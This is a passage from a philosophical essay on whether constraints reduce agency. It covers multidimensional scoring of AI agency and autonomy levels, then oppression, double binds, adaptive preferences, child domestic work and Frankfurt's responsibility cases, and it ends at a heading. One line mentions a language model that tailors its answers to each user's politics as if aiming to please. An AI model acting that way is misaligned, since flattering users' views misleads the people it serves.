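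This is strong evidence that agency doesn't decrease in step with options, at least if agency includes exercising a capacity as well as having one. It is also an example of hidden agency, because a guard who didn't know the code might have thought he was hearing the pipes.

Constraint doesn't necessarily make people better agents. A steep path demands more of a walker's legs than a flat one, but it doesn't make them stronger that day. We are also more likely to hear about prisoners who invented or learned a code than about those who gave up. And many narrow situations demand no planning at all. A man whose guards make him sit facing a wall all day has few options and nothing to work out. A chess player with only one legal move doesn't have to think about it, but a player with forty, only one of which avoids defeat, may have to think very hard.

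How much skill a situation demands therefore depends less on how many options there are than on how hard it is to find and carry out a good one. Giddens similarly thought that much of the predictability of everyday life exists because people skilfully bring it about.

A defender of the reach view could fairly reply that the prisoner's skill was impressive because he had so little power, and that it did not make up for the power he had lost. He needed twenty-three knocks to communicate one word, and he could not use the effort of planning them for anything else. De Beauvoir makes a similar complaint about oppression, that it can leave a person's will and intelligence intact but force her to use them up on getting through the day.

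## Scoring AI systems on several dimensions of agency

The prisoner who knocked messages on his wall had lost most of his power over events but could still plan. We could record these two facts separately instead of asking whether he was more or less of an agent. Several researchers have proposed doing this for AI systems, giving each system a profile of scores, one for each dimension of agency. A constraint can then lower some scores without changing the others.

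### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes these dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* means seeking out certain states and keeping them up when something disturbs them. Bacteria do this, and so does a chess program. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps returning to.
- *Autonomy* means starting to act without somebody else setting one off. Animals can do this, but ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. A system has more autonomy if it also learns about the world instead of relying on what its designer built in.
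- *Efficacy* means affecting the world without anyone else having to carry out the action.
- *Planning* means making decisions that depend on one another over time. At a minimum, the system must have learned that some outcomes are useful because they lead to others.
- *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. Dung suggests that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

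His concept of autonomy is closer to operational autonomy than to self-government. He treats goal-directedness as basic, because a robot that moved at random could start by itself and knock things over but would not be pursuing anything. The other four dimensions can vary independently.

People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, may score high on every dimension of agency except efficacy. Dung concludes that they are agents with diminished agency. He does not say this of paraplegics, who have many other ways to affect their surroundings.

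His conclusion about locked-in patients depends on counting efficacy as part of agency, which is what the reach view and the capacity view disagree about. Someone who holds the capacity view could accept every score in the patient's profile and say that the low efficacy score describes his situation rather than his agency. Efficacy in this sense also differs from influence. A locked-in patient who changes his will by moving his eyes may affect his family more than a healthy neighbour affects hers, but his efficacy is still low because someone else has to write the new will down.

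### The man with the sprinkler

Writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI safety, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as acting as if one were trying to push the world in some direction. In their example, Mr Jones can turn on his garden sprinkler or leave it off, so he has *degrees of freedom*. His choice also has *influence*, because it affects how green his grass is. They point out that the same language model has much more influence if millions of people use it than if only its developers do.

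They think *adaptation* matters most. Suppose someone replaces Mr Jones's lawn with grass that needs less water. If he waters to keep the grass green, he will water less once he finds out, whereas a timer would run the sprinkler as before. They represent this with a causal diagram that has one variable for whether he waters and another for how green the grass is. They then add variables for his watering policy and for how grass responds to water. An arrow from the grass's response to his policy shows that he would change his habits if the grass changed. He could not adapt this way if someone dyed the grass green after he had decided whether to water.

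This suggests an experiment to find agents by changing how the world works and seeing whether a system adapts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also divide adaptation into four parts: how fast the system adapts, how well, to how many changes in its surroundings, and to how many goals.

*Coherence* means pursuing the same goal from one decision to the next. A government can spend decades on a railway, but AutoGPT, an early AI agent, soon strayed from its task. The last dimension is *self-preservation*, which matters because an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue anything. A satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed but does nothing to keep itself running. A system can score high on some of the eight dimensions and low on others. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

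In a footnote, they add that a completely paralysed person who has no way to choose an action is not an agent in their sense, though they accept that other people use the word differently. They also hold that agency is relative to a *frame*, meaning the variables in the model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency relative to a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, even if he could still walk around his garden.

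The second commitment weakens the first. Monti's patient, who answered questions from inside a brain scanner, is an agent relative to a model that includes the scanner's recordings, but not relative to one that includes only his arms and legs. Mr Jones is the same man after his sprinkler breaks, so his loss of agency in that frame mainly reflects the state of the sprinkler.

### Does agency depend on how we look?

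Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every part of agency is relative in this way. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: a boundary, actions that start in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adjusts to reach that goal. They claim that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the facts do not settle.

One example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. We also have to choose what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. If a system always gives the same response to the same input,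 we can call it adaptive because its responses vary with its inputs, or fixed because the rule behind them never changes.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally define a frame or prove their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. Several frames may be possible without being equally good. We can predict the broken thermostat perfectly from the fact that it is stuck, so giving it a goal adds nothing. A working thermostat turns the heating on when someone opens a window and off when the sun comes in, and its goal sums up this behavior in a few words.

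Where we draw an agent's boundary affects how we describe a constraint. If someone takes away a person's stick, we can say the person has lost either a part of themselves or a tool. People who describe the loss differently can still agree on how far the person can now reach.

### What the system can do, and who has to approve it

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is acting without outside direction, and a system at level 5 of autonomy does everything without oversight. No fully autonomous agent is in operation yet, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly to balancing many subgoals, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

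Efficacy depends on how much a system controls and how much its surroundings matter. A system with little control scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it acts through people and 3 if it acts on physical things. AlphaGo scores 1 because it affects only a game, while an early ChatGPT without tools scores 2 because it can influence what people think and decide. Dung's definition gives the opposite order. He says a program playing a video game has low efficacy and a text-only model has none, because its text has an effect only if people act on it. The two accounts use "efficacy" for different quantities, so we can't compare their scores directly.

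Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, a 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with tools, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. We can't attribute the differences to the tools, because the models differ too, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly credit the newer model's stronger reasoning. But they also say that a single model's profile may "vary hugely" with its tools and environment. They leave open the question of when such a change produces a different agent.

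In an engineering paper about settings such as public offices, Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. They divide it into five levels:

1. The system works only with the text that someone gives it.
2. It can also use tools in a closed space, for example to find missing fields in a form.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
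4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

A system's agency depends on its access to information as well as tools, so an operator can lower the system's agency by hiding a file from it. A tool raises a system's agency only if it adds to what the system can achieve.

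Safin and Balta treat operational autonomy separately and adapt its levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines them by what the user does. In its main example, a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the model, tools and request stay the same at every level. As an *operator*, she plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports when she asks. As a *collaborator*, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its share. As a *consultant*, she comments while the agent plans and does the work. As an *approver*, she only has to agree to risky steps, and as an *observer*, she only monitors the agent.

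Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. They say it has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback may have high agency and low autonomy. Safin and Balta think designers should consider the two together, because people catch fewer mistakes when they check less often. They are comfortable with an agent that monitors new legislation by itself and posts briefings, provided it cannot alter official records.

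Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but Safin and Balta's levels measure only what the system could carry out. A model that can make payments falls from level 5 to level 1 when its operators disconnect all its tools, even if the model itself doesn't change. Defining agency by these levels is useful to someone deciding which tools to connect, but it assumes the reach view, as Tsiokos's definition does, so it can't be used to support that view.

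### A thermostat, a model, and the same model with tools

Consider again the chat model whose operators connect it to the web, email and a means of payment, this time with software that calls it repeatedly until it finishes a task. Applying the definitions above gives roughly these results:

| Dimension | Proposed by | Thermostat | Text-only model | Same model with tools | Does the entry change? |
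|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Dung | Minimal: keeps a room at a set temperature | At least minimal | Same | No |
| Autonomy | Dung | Runs by itself once installed | Waits for each prompt | Needs a request, then continues alone | **Yes** |
| Efficacy | Dung | Heats one room directly | None: people must act on its text | Acts directly through websites, emails and payments | **Yes** |
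| Planning | Dung | None | Can write a plan with several steps | Can also carry out the plan and revise it | **Partly** |
| Acting for reasons | Dung | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Degrees of freedom | MacDermott and colleagues | Heater settings | Any text | Any text, some of which triggers an action | **Yes** |
| Generality | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One task | Many kinds of task | Much the same | Little |
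| What it can perceive and affect | Safin and Balta | One temperature and one heater | Level 1 | Level 5 | **Yes** |

The last two systems use the same trained model, so every change comes from what the operators attached to it. The entries that change most are those for what the model can do and whether a person has to help.

Planning is harder to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that memory and access to outside knowledge can let a system pursue more complex goals. A model that forgets each conversation cannot follow a plan for a month, but it might if the software around it kept notes. Whether the notes give the agent an opportunity or make it more capable depends on whether we count that software as part of the agent.

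### Are an AI system's goals its own?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) would object to scoring current AI systems as agents at all. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they argue that these systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work "within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives".

This could mean that AI systems have limited options or limited ends, which are the things an agent can aim at. A prisoner has few options but can adopt many ends, while a rich fanatic may have thousands of options but only one end, which he cannot question.

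Having limited options doesn't rule something out as an agent, because every agent has limits. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) characterises an agent's autonomy by how circumstances restrict the agent, on the grounds that circumstances always influence what is up to the agent. Operators can also remove many of a model's limits by giving it tools.

The objection is stronger if it concerns ends, but "rigid" and "pre-programmed" do not describe language models well. Engineers choose what to reward during training, but they do not write aims into the model, and it may acquire aims they never intended. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a model that adapts its answers to each user's politics, as if it aimed to please. Users can also give one model a different task every minute. Formosa and colleagues' example of basic agency is a bacterium, whose goal is survival.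 It did not choose that goal and cannot exchange it for another, so if bacteria are agents, having a fixed end does not rule out agency.

Their best reply is that the bacterium's end is its own. It keeps itself alive by swimming away from poison. A language model does not stop existing when it gives a wrong answer, and people gave it whatever aims it has. This reply now depends on whose end it is rather than how rigid it is. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that two speakers at a May 2026 symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Clémence Bergerot, likewise stressed that AI systems get their goals from outside. Another speaker, Jeff Sebo, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape them.

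Sebo's warning seems right about the origin of goals. A woman who became a doctor because her parents insisted still acts when she treats a patient. Formosa and colleagues could answer that she can examine and reject the values her parents gave her, which they think current AI cannot do. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed its values, but such people still plan, choose and act for reasons. Formosa and colleagues use the comparison to argue that AI lacks self-government. It may show that, but it does not show that AI lacks agency.

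They also say that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. A conversation usually leaves the trained model unchanged, but the model can use what someone told it ten minutes earlier, and with tools it can read an error message and try something else. This is limited learning, but it is more than following a fixed script.

Formosa and colleagues also hold that poor options reduce autonomy. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who in their version can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They conclude that he does not direct his own life. A rope would solve that problem, and he would climb out with the goals he already had. Tools might similarly give a model more options, but they would not make its goals its own.

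Their strongest claim is therefore that an agent's goals must be rooted in keeping itself going. Like Barandiaran's requirement that an agent have a metabolism, this is mainly a decision about how to define agency. It excludes both the text-only model and the model with tools, so it gives no reason to think that constraints determine whether a model is an agent.

### When a single score is needed

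A profile gives a single degree of agency only if someone decides how much each dimension counts. Dung accepts this and thinks it may not always be meaningful to ask which of two systems has more agency. But he allows that system A has more agency than system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

We cannot use this rule to rank the thermostat against the text-only model, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning. But the model with tools has more agency than the same model without them, because some of its scores are higher and none is lower.

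The rule therefore implies that a pure loss of options reduces agency if it lowers efficacy, whatever weights we choose. But someone who holds the capacity view would remove efficacy from the list and score only the abilities that an agent keeps when it loses its tools. The two versions of the model would then get the same score. The disagreement is about which dimensions belong on the list, and we cannot settle it by scoring more systems.

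In other cases, the ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. The car's total is 14, against 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but if we count generality three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Adding the scores also assumes that a step from 3 to 4 means as much on one dimension as on another, which nobody has shown.

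Someone who has to rank systems may still need a single score. A regulator with ten inspectors and two hundred systems has to decide which to inspect first, and a company may want stricter checks for some of its agents than for others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score already contains weights, since it gives a 3 both to slight control over physical things and to moderate control through people. They say users may need to adjust these weights for particular purposes.

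The purpose should determine the weights. An office worried about mistaken payments should give most weight to whether a system can make changes that are hard to undo. A teacher choosing a program to help pupils plan essays can ignore that. Neither set of weights would measure how much of an agent the system is.

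## Agency under oppression and poverty

Whether constraints lessen agency is a practical question for anyone writing about people who are oppressed or poor. A writer might describe girls who work as maids for little or no pay as helpless, which would be insulting and often false. If the writer instead describes how cleverly the girls manage their employers, readers might conclude that they are doing well enough. The philosopher Serene Khader named this problem the *agency dilemma* in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Webster's *Socially Embedded Agency* quotes her description of it as a "balancing act", in which feminists try to present deprived people as agents without hiding what has happened to them.

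Some philosophers argue that oppression leaves people in charge of some decisions, such as whether to walk or cycle to work. Others point out that even severely oppressed people plan and act intentionally. Webster thinks neither argument is enough, because the first leaves out decisions as important as choosing a career, and the second shows only that oppressed people have a minimal kind of agency.

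### The professor who is asked to mentor

In *Oppressive Double Binds*, Hirji (2021) imagines a professor without a permanent post who is the only woman and the only person of colour in her philosophy department. Students from underrepresented groups keep coming to her for advice and support. If she helps them, more of them may stay in philosophy, which would benefit her as well as them. But the work takes time from her research, and doing it helps maintain a system in which people like her carry an extra load and are less likely to succeed. If she refuses, she helps keep the profession as it is.

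Frye's essay comparing oppression to a birdcage used the term *double bind* for situations in which oppressed people have very few options and are penalized whichever they choose. Hirji thinks a lack of good options cannot be what distinguishes these situations, because people often face choices with far worse consequences than the professor's. The professor's options also have some value. Mentoring may persuade a student not to give up, and the professor could rightly be proud of that.

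Not every choice between morality and self-interest is a double bind. A company director who can earn a bonus by damaging the environment faces such a choice, but he is not in a double bind. Hirji also thinks that describing the professor's situation as this kind of choice wrongly treats her own good and the fight against oppression as separate things, so that she could secure one by giving up the other. If she spends her time on mentoring and her career fails, she will be in a worse position to change the profession, and colleagues may take her failure as evidence that women are worse at philosophy. If she refuses to mentor in order to protect her career, she strengthens the arrangements that limit how far it can go. Mentoring only a few students leaves her with some of each problem.

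A white male politician who would lose votes by speaking up for asylum seekers is in a different position from the professor. He may have to give up his career for a cause, but the mistreatment of asylum seekers does not limit his own prospects, and his losing an election would not in itself set them back. Whichever good the professor pursues, she also damages it to some degree. Hirji writes that people in double binds become "a mechanism in their own oppression".

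Some people seem to do well by complying. Hirji considers a woman who earns a good living by promoting misogynist views on a conservative news channel, and argues that her success is precarious because her employers will punish her if she stops complying. This is a plausible prediction about her career, but she might be lucky and stay successful.

### What the double bind limits

Hirji argues that the professor can be fully autonomous, because nobody threatens or deceives her and she can choose rationally and in line with her values.

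One could object that society coerces a woman in a double bind through the options it offers her. Ann Cudd made a similar argument in her 1994 article "Oppression by Choice". She counts it as a kind of coercion when the wage gap makes it rational for women to act as Lisa did in Haslanger's example. Hirji replies that if double binds were coercion, a woman would be coerced whenever she decided whether to shave her legs. Hirji would rather keep the word "coercion" for debates about consent and about when we may overrule people for their own good.

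Suzy Killmister has suggested instead that double binds reduce autonomy by making people act against some of their own values. But someone choosing between a job in philosophy and one in community organising may also have to neglect some of her values without being in a double bind. And a woman who has completely absorbed the norm that women should shave their legs may feel no conflict, although Hirji thinks she is still in a double bind.

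Hirji therefore concludes that double binds limit agency. She suggests that the "full expression" of agency depends partly on what a person's options are like, and that someone cannot fully express their agency if they can pursue an aim only in ways that undermine it. She admits that this is vague, and she does not offer a theory of agency.

Most measures of how much an agent can do would miss this kind of loss. The professor has several options, and her choice makes a large difference to her students and herself, so she would score high on a count of options or a measure of influence. A measure of how well she can reach her goals would show a loss, but it would also show one for the politician.

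It is less clear that the professor has lost any agency. Hirji herself describes agency as the capacity to act and says circumstances can stop people from expressing it after they have developed it. A defender of the capacity view could agree and add that the professor is as much of an agent as ever.

The phrase "to some degree" is also too broad. It covers a man who runs to stay healthy and wears out his knees a little, but we don't think this limits his agency. The professor's case may differ because the damage is greater, or because it comes from an unjust system. If injustice makes the difference, the double bind may be a serious wrong without making her less of an agent.

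### Negotiating with social norms

Webster uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost the other way round. She holds that oppression, including double binds, undermines autonomy, and she looks for a kind of agency that survives oppression.

One of her examples is Jane, an Asian woman who is good at her job and willingly does data entry outside her role. Jane notices that some junior colleagues are getting management training. She comes to think that her race and sex may have affected how the company treats her, and even how she thinks she ought to behave. She still does not apply for a leadership post, because she would rather be thought helpful than bothersome.

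Many theories of autonomy look for the attitude that represents what Jane really wants. Frankfurt identified it with her desires about which desires should move her, and Gary Watson identified it with her values. Webster replies that oppression can shape any of these attitudes. Other theories require a coherent self or wholehearted commitment, but Jane is divided, and oppression can also produce wholehearted commitments.

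Webster describes *socially embedded agency* as the skill of negotiating between social features, such as norms, stereotypes and one's own socially shaped desires. Someone who negotiates this way notices which norms apply, considers how others will react, and accepts some demands while resisting others. A woman might speak up about gender equality at staff meetings but keep quiet about other things she cares about, because she can't fight over all of them.

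People have this skill to different degrees, and Webster thinks members of privileged groups often have less because they need it less, although they may have more autonomy. She accepts that they may have more agency in another sense, since they are better able to act on what they are wholeheartedly committed to.

Webster's account fits Jane well but is less helpful for someone who feels no conflict. Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and gladly moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as unimportant. Webster thinks the agency she describes does not appear in such extreme cases. Her answer to the agency dilemma therefore works best for people who have begun to question their situation and leaves out those who are hardest to describe as agents.

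### How much of the disagreement is about words

Much of the disagreement between Hirji and Webster is about words. Both could accept that Jane and the professor act for reasons and plan with skill, and that their circumstances make them lose something whatever they choose. They would then disagree about whether to call what the women have lost "agency" or "autonomy". Hirji expects this objection, and says that readers who prefer a broader concept of autonomy can take her to have described a neglected part of it.

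Hirji and Webster disagree about whether a value that comes from oppression is the agent's own. Hirji says a woman who has absorbed a norm of beauty can act in line with her deeply held values while harming her own interests. Webster thinks her holding those values may itself be an effect of oppression.

The difference affects what would help. If the department shared out the mentoring and counted it towards promotion, much of the professor's problem would disappear, though her mind would be the same. If everyone stopped caring whether women shave their legs, some women would still want to shave theirs, and we would have to ask whether that wish was their own.

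### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called a preference *adaptive* if it forms when someone unconsciously stops wanting what she cannot have because wanting it is unpleasant. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. The man in Locke's locked room wants to stay because he longed to see his friend, so his preference need not be adaptive. It would be adaptive if he came to dislike the outdoors because he couldn't get out.

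Adaptive preferences change an agent's aims without removing options or damaging the ability to plan. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour could still plan well how to get something else. Adaptive preferences therefore raise a question about self-government more than about agency.

A preference can be a person's own even if a lack of options helped to produce it. Someone who fails to get into medical school may train as a nurse and come to love the work, and few people would say that her career is not her own. Natalie Stoljar's "feminist intuition" concerns only preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity, which she argued in 2000 cannot be autonomous. Hill's deferential wife may be entirely happy with her preferences, but for Stoljar this does not settle whether they are autonomous, because the same norms may have taught her to be happy with them.

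Khader is much more willing to treat such choices as the woman's own. Much of what outsiders take for an adapted preference may be sensible planning by someone with bad options. Webster objects that, on Khader's account, a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband acts autonomously. Catriona Mackenzie, whom Webster quotes, thinks Khader confuses governing oneself with finding effective means to one's ends.

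Mackenzie is right that these are different. The example also shows why we can't infer what a woman wants from whether she complies. She may hate the risk but fear a beating more. Stoljar's claim would apply to her only if an oppressive norm had shaped what she wants, for instance if she had come to believe that a wife ought to submit.

Officials may feel entitled to overrule a woman if we say that her preferences are not her own, and may think there is nothing to put right if we say that they are. Khader offers a way to avoid this choice. Cesarano (2023) explains in *Patriarchal Bargains and Responsibility for Structural Injustice* that Khader wants people from different cultures to work out, in actual public discussion, a minimal account of what a decent life requires. The account would include adequate nutrition, for example, but not particular foods. We could then say that a woman's situation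 is bad for her without claiming that she does not know what she wants. However, Khader doubts that any existing list of requirements is acceptable enough across cultures, and a list would not show whether the deferential wife's preferences are her own.

Hirji argues that people cannot escape a double bind by changing what they want, because the bind damages interests they have whether or not they care about them. This is persuasive when the interest is safety or an income. The claim that a contented person has an interest in resisting oppression is more open to dispute.

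### Thin and thick agency

Some researchers have tried to resolve the dilemma by treating agency as a matter of degree. Klocker (2007), in *An example of 'thin' agency*, studied child domestic workers in the Iringa region of Tanzania. These workers are under 18 and cook, clean, run errands or look after children in other people's homes. They usually live with their employers, who pay them in cash or in kind. Klocker employed three former child domestic workers, aged 14, 16 and 18, as researchers. *Negotiating Change*, a later paper, reports that the project ran from 2005 to 2007 and that employers were also asked how to improve working arrangements.

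A child has *thin* agency if she acts under severe restrictions and *thick* agency if she has a wide range of options, with many degrees in between. Poverty, youth and gender can all make agency thinner. Olayiwola (2023) explains in *On exploitation, agency and child domestic work* that Klocker used these terms to counter the belief that child domestic workers are passive and ignorant.

These terms let a writer say both that a girl is an agent and that her circumstances are terrible. But they measure the range of options around a child, so better wages would thicken her agency even if she got no better at making decisions. The reach view is therefore part of the definition. A defender of the capacity view could use the same scale and call it a scale of opportunity. Klocker's study gives this reading some support, because three teenagers who had been domestic workers were able to work as researchers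 once someone gave them the chance. But Klocker had picked those three for the job, so their success is weak evidence about other child domestic workers.

Later writers on childhood have objected to treating agency as something a child possesses. Sutterlüty and Tisdall, for example, describe it as relational, arising between children and the people around them. Others warn against assuming that agency is always good. Olayiwola draws on this work and does not reject Klocker's terms, but the study's interviews show how hard it would be for an outsider to judge how much agency a child has.

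The study included 49 child domestic workers and 53 adults in and around the Nigerian cities of Lagos, Ibadan and Abeokuta. One 13-year-old left her employer's children with a neighbour and hid at a friend's house overnight to show that she was serious about leaving. A 12-year-old did not tell her parents what she disliked about her employer because she was afraid they would confront the woman, who might then punish her. A 17-year-old also said nothing at home, because her father had no money and she thought he would feel he had failed her.

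The two girls stayed silent for different reasons. Workers aged 15 and over were generally less likely than younger ones to tell their families about bad treatment, though they often had more say in where they worked. Judging agency by visible resistance might therefore give the lowest scores to the people with the most control.

Olayiwola concludes that even doing "nothing" to escape exploitation can be an exercise of agency. This seems true of the 17-year-old, who had thought about it and decided. But if inaction always counted as agency, the claim that a child has agency would be impossible to disprove, since leaving, staying, complaining and keeping quiet would all count as evidence for it. The dogs in Seligman and Maier's experiment also stayed where they were. To distinguish chosen inaction from helplessness, we need to know whether a child has considered other options and would take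 a better one.

Interviews can provide this evidence, but only about children researchers can reach. Olayiwola found the first participants through existing contacts and asked employers or other responsible adults for consent. The most isolated children are probably missing from the sample, so we should be careful with the finding that almost all the workers had friends or neighbours who could help them run away.

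### When the alternatives are worse

A 16-year-old in the Nigerian study said he would stay with his employer because nothing would improve if he went back to his village, where he had not been able to read. Olayiwola cites evidence that some children whom campaigners had "rescued" from domestic work later returned to it. If a child took a job because it was the least bad option, removing her from it leaves her worse off unless somebody provides an alternative.

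Defenders of sweatshops often argue similarly. If a factory owner and a worker both gain from a voluntary agreement, they say, the agreement cannot be morally worse than no agreement. Landstrom replies in *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds* that people deciding whether to work in a sweatshop face a form of oppressive double bind. In the pattern Hirji describes, a worker who accepts the job can feed her family but helps to sustain the system that keeps her wages low, while a worker who refuses it may be too poor to fight that system.

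Her agreement, even if it is rational and her own, is weak evidence that the terms are fair, because she might have accepted almost any terms better than hunger. It doesn't follow that closing the factory would help her.

### How other people take up an act

The political theorist Sharon Krause argues in *Freedom Beyond Sovereignty* (2015) that agency depends partly on other people. In her view, being an agent includes having effects in the world that express who one is, and other people help determine those effects by how they interpret and respond to what one does.

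Webster discusses a similar idea from Alisa Bierria. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news agencies published two very similar photographs of people carrying food through deep water. One caption said that two white people had found bread and soda at a shop, while the other said that a young Black man had looted a shop.

He may have had the same aim and used the same skill as the people in the other photograph. If so, the capacity view implies that the caption did not reduce his agency, although it could have led to his arrest. Krause has a better case when an act cannot succeed without other people's cooperation. If a manager's staff treat her instructions as suggestions because she is a woman, she cannot give an order, even if she says the right words. She lacks an option that a male manager has, although nobody has physically stopped or threatened her.

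Still, the obstacle is the staff's attitudes, and she could give orders as soon as those changed. If she is less of an agent in the meantime, her staff can make her less of one simply by ignoring her. Krause, who thinks social inequality can impair agency, may accept this, but most people would probably say that the staff had taken away her authority. Repeated treatment of this kind can also change a person. Webster notes that someone whose polite remarks strike others as aggressive may become reluctant to speak, which could in time weaken her ability to speak up.

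### Judging people who comply

In *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988), Deniz Kandiyoti argued that different forms of male dominance give women different "rules of the game", and that women respond with different strategies. She called the constraints they plan within *patriarchal bargains*. Philosophers now often use the term for the trades women make under those constraints, such as being submissive in return for security and respect.

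Cesarano (2026), in *Patriarchal Bargains as Oppressive Double Binds*, defines a patriarchal bargain as a double bind in which a woman intentionally does what is best for herself by complying with an oppressive norm, although resisting it would be morally better. One way Cesarano considers of judging such a woman comes from Iris Marion Young, who thought that everyone involved in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, without necessarily being to blame for it. Cesarano thinks this view does not easily explain why a woman is not blameworthy if she understands what her choice involves and could have refused without an unreasonable sacrifice.

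The other way is to look back at what the woman did and ask whether she is morally responsible for it. Cesarano worries that this may draw attention away from the system that limited her choices. Looking back this way may also make women feel guilty and ashamed, and so discourage them from working together to change things.

An example from Cesarano's earlier paper shows the difficulty. Shreya, a Black lawyer, goes along with her colleagues' racist and sexist demands because objecting would endanger her career. She may intend to resist later, when she has more power. Suppose she reaches a senior position and could object with little risk, but she denies that anything has changed and keeps complying.

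If we say that oppression has undermined Shreya's autonomy, we have some reason to excuse her. But we then have to say that she is not governing herself, although she seems to understand her situation and to be pursuing her own plans. If her autonomy is intact, as Hirji's account allows, being in a double bind does not automatically excuse her. We can't fairly criticise her for failing to avoid supporting the system, because every option she had would have supported it. But Hirji accepts that one option in a double bind can be morally better than another, so we can still ask whether Shreya should have chosen a better one.

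Cesarano also reports the argument that a woman is not at fault for keeping a norm in place if it would survive without her compliance. If this is right, it weakens Hirji's claim too, since a woman whose compliance hardly affects the norm hardly harms herself by supporting it. But people can do more direct harm: if Shreya lets her colleagues give all the dull work to junior women, those women are worse off, whatever happens to the norm.

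Jalloh (2026), in *Prospects for a Progressive Critique of Self-Sexualizing Rap Music*, applies Hirji's account to Black women rappers who sexualise themselves. Some critics accuse them of helping to oppress Black women, while others praise them as empowering. Jalloh thinks progressive critics should criticise the norms that constrain these women and the media that spread those norms, rather than individual rappers. This seems fair to a performer who has little influence over what the media promote. It is less convincing for Shreya once she helps run the firm, because she can then change some of its norms.

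## Blame and moral status when options are few

Few people would blame a bank clerk for opening the safe when a robber holds a gun to her child. But philosophers have described cases in which someone has no alternative and still seems fully to blame, so a lack of choice may not be what excuses her. These cases also cast doubt on the idea that people with fewer options are less responsible for what they do, and therefore perhaps lesser agents.

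### Jones and Black

We usually hold people responsible only for what they control. On one common view, a person controls an action if she could have done something else (*Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Almost everyone accepted that responsibility requires this ability until Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it does not. He called this requirement the *principle of alternate possibilities*.

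Frankfurt started with threats. Suppose Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and thinks only of the penalty, he is not to blame for the act. But if he acts on his original reasons, Frankfurt thought he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had not already decided. Coercion excuses people when it explains why they acted, not simply because it leaves them no alternative.

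One could object that Jones did have a way out, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. Suppose a man called Black wants Jones to burn down a barn, but will intervene only if he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to leave the barn alone, he will force him to burn it, by hypnosis or by controlling his brain directly. But Jones decides to burn the barn for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

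Jones could not have avoided burning the barn, but he seems fully to blame. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt thought it would be odd to excuse Jones because of a fact that played no part in what he did. Frankfurt instead proposed the principle that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

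A lack of options can still excuse some failures. Suppose the man in Locke's locked room hears someone outside crying for help and decides to keep talking to his friend. We can blame him for not trying the door, but it is harder to blame him for failing to reach the person, because the lock would have stopped him. In a similar example that Peter van Inwagen gave in 1978, a man decides not to phone the police about a crime, unaware that the phone is dead. One explanation for why these cases differ from Jones's is that Black never did anything, so the fire came from Jones's decision alone, while the door was locked before Locke's man decided.

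### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

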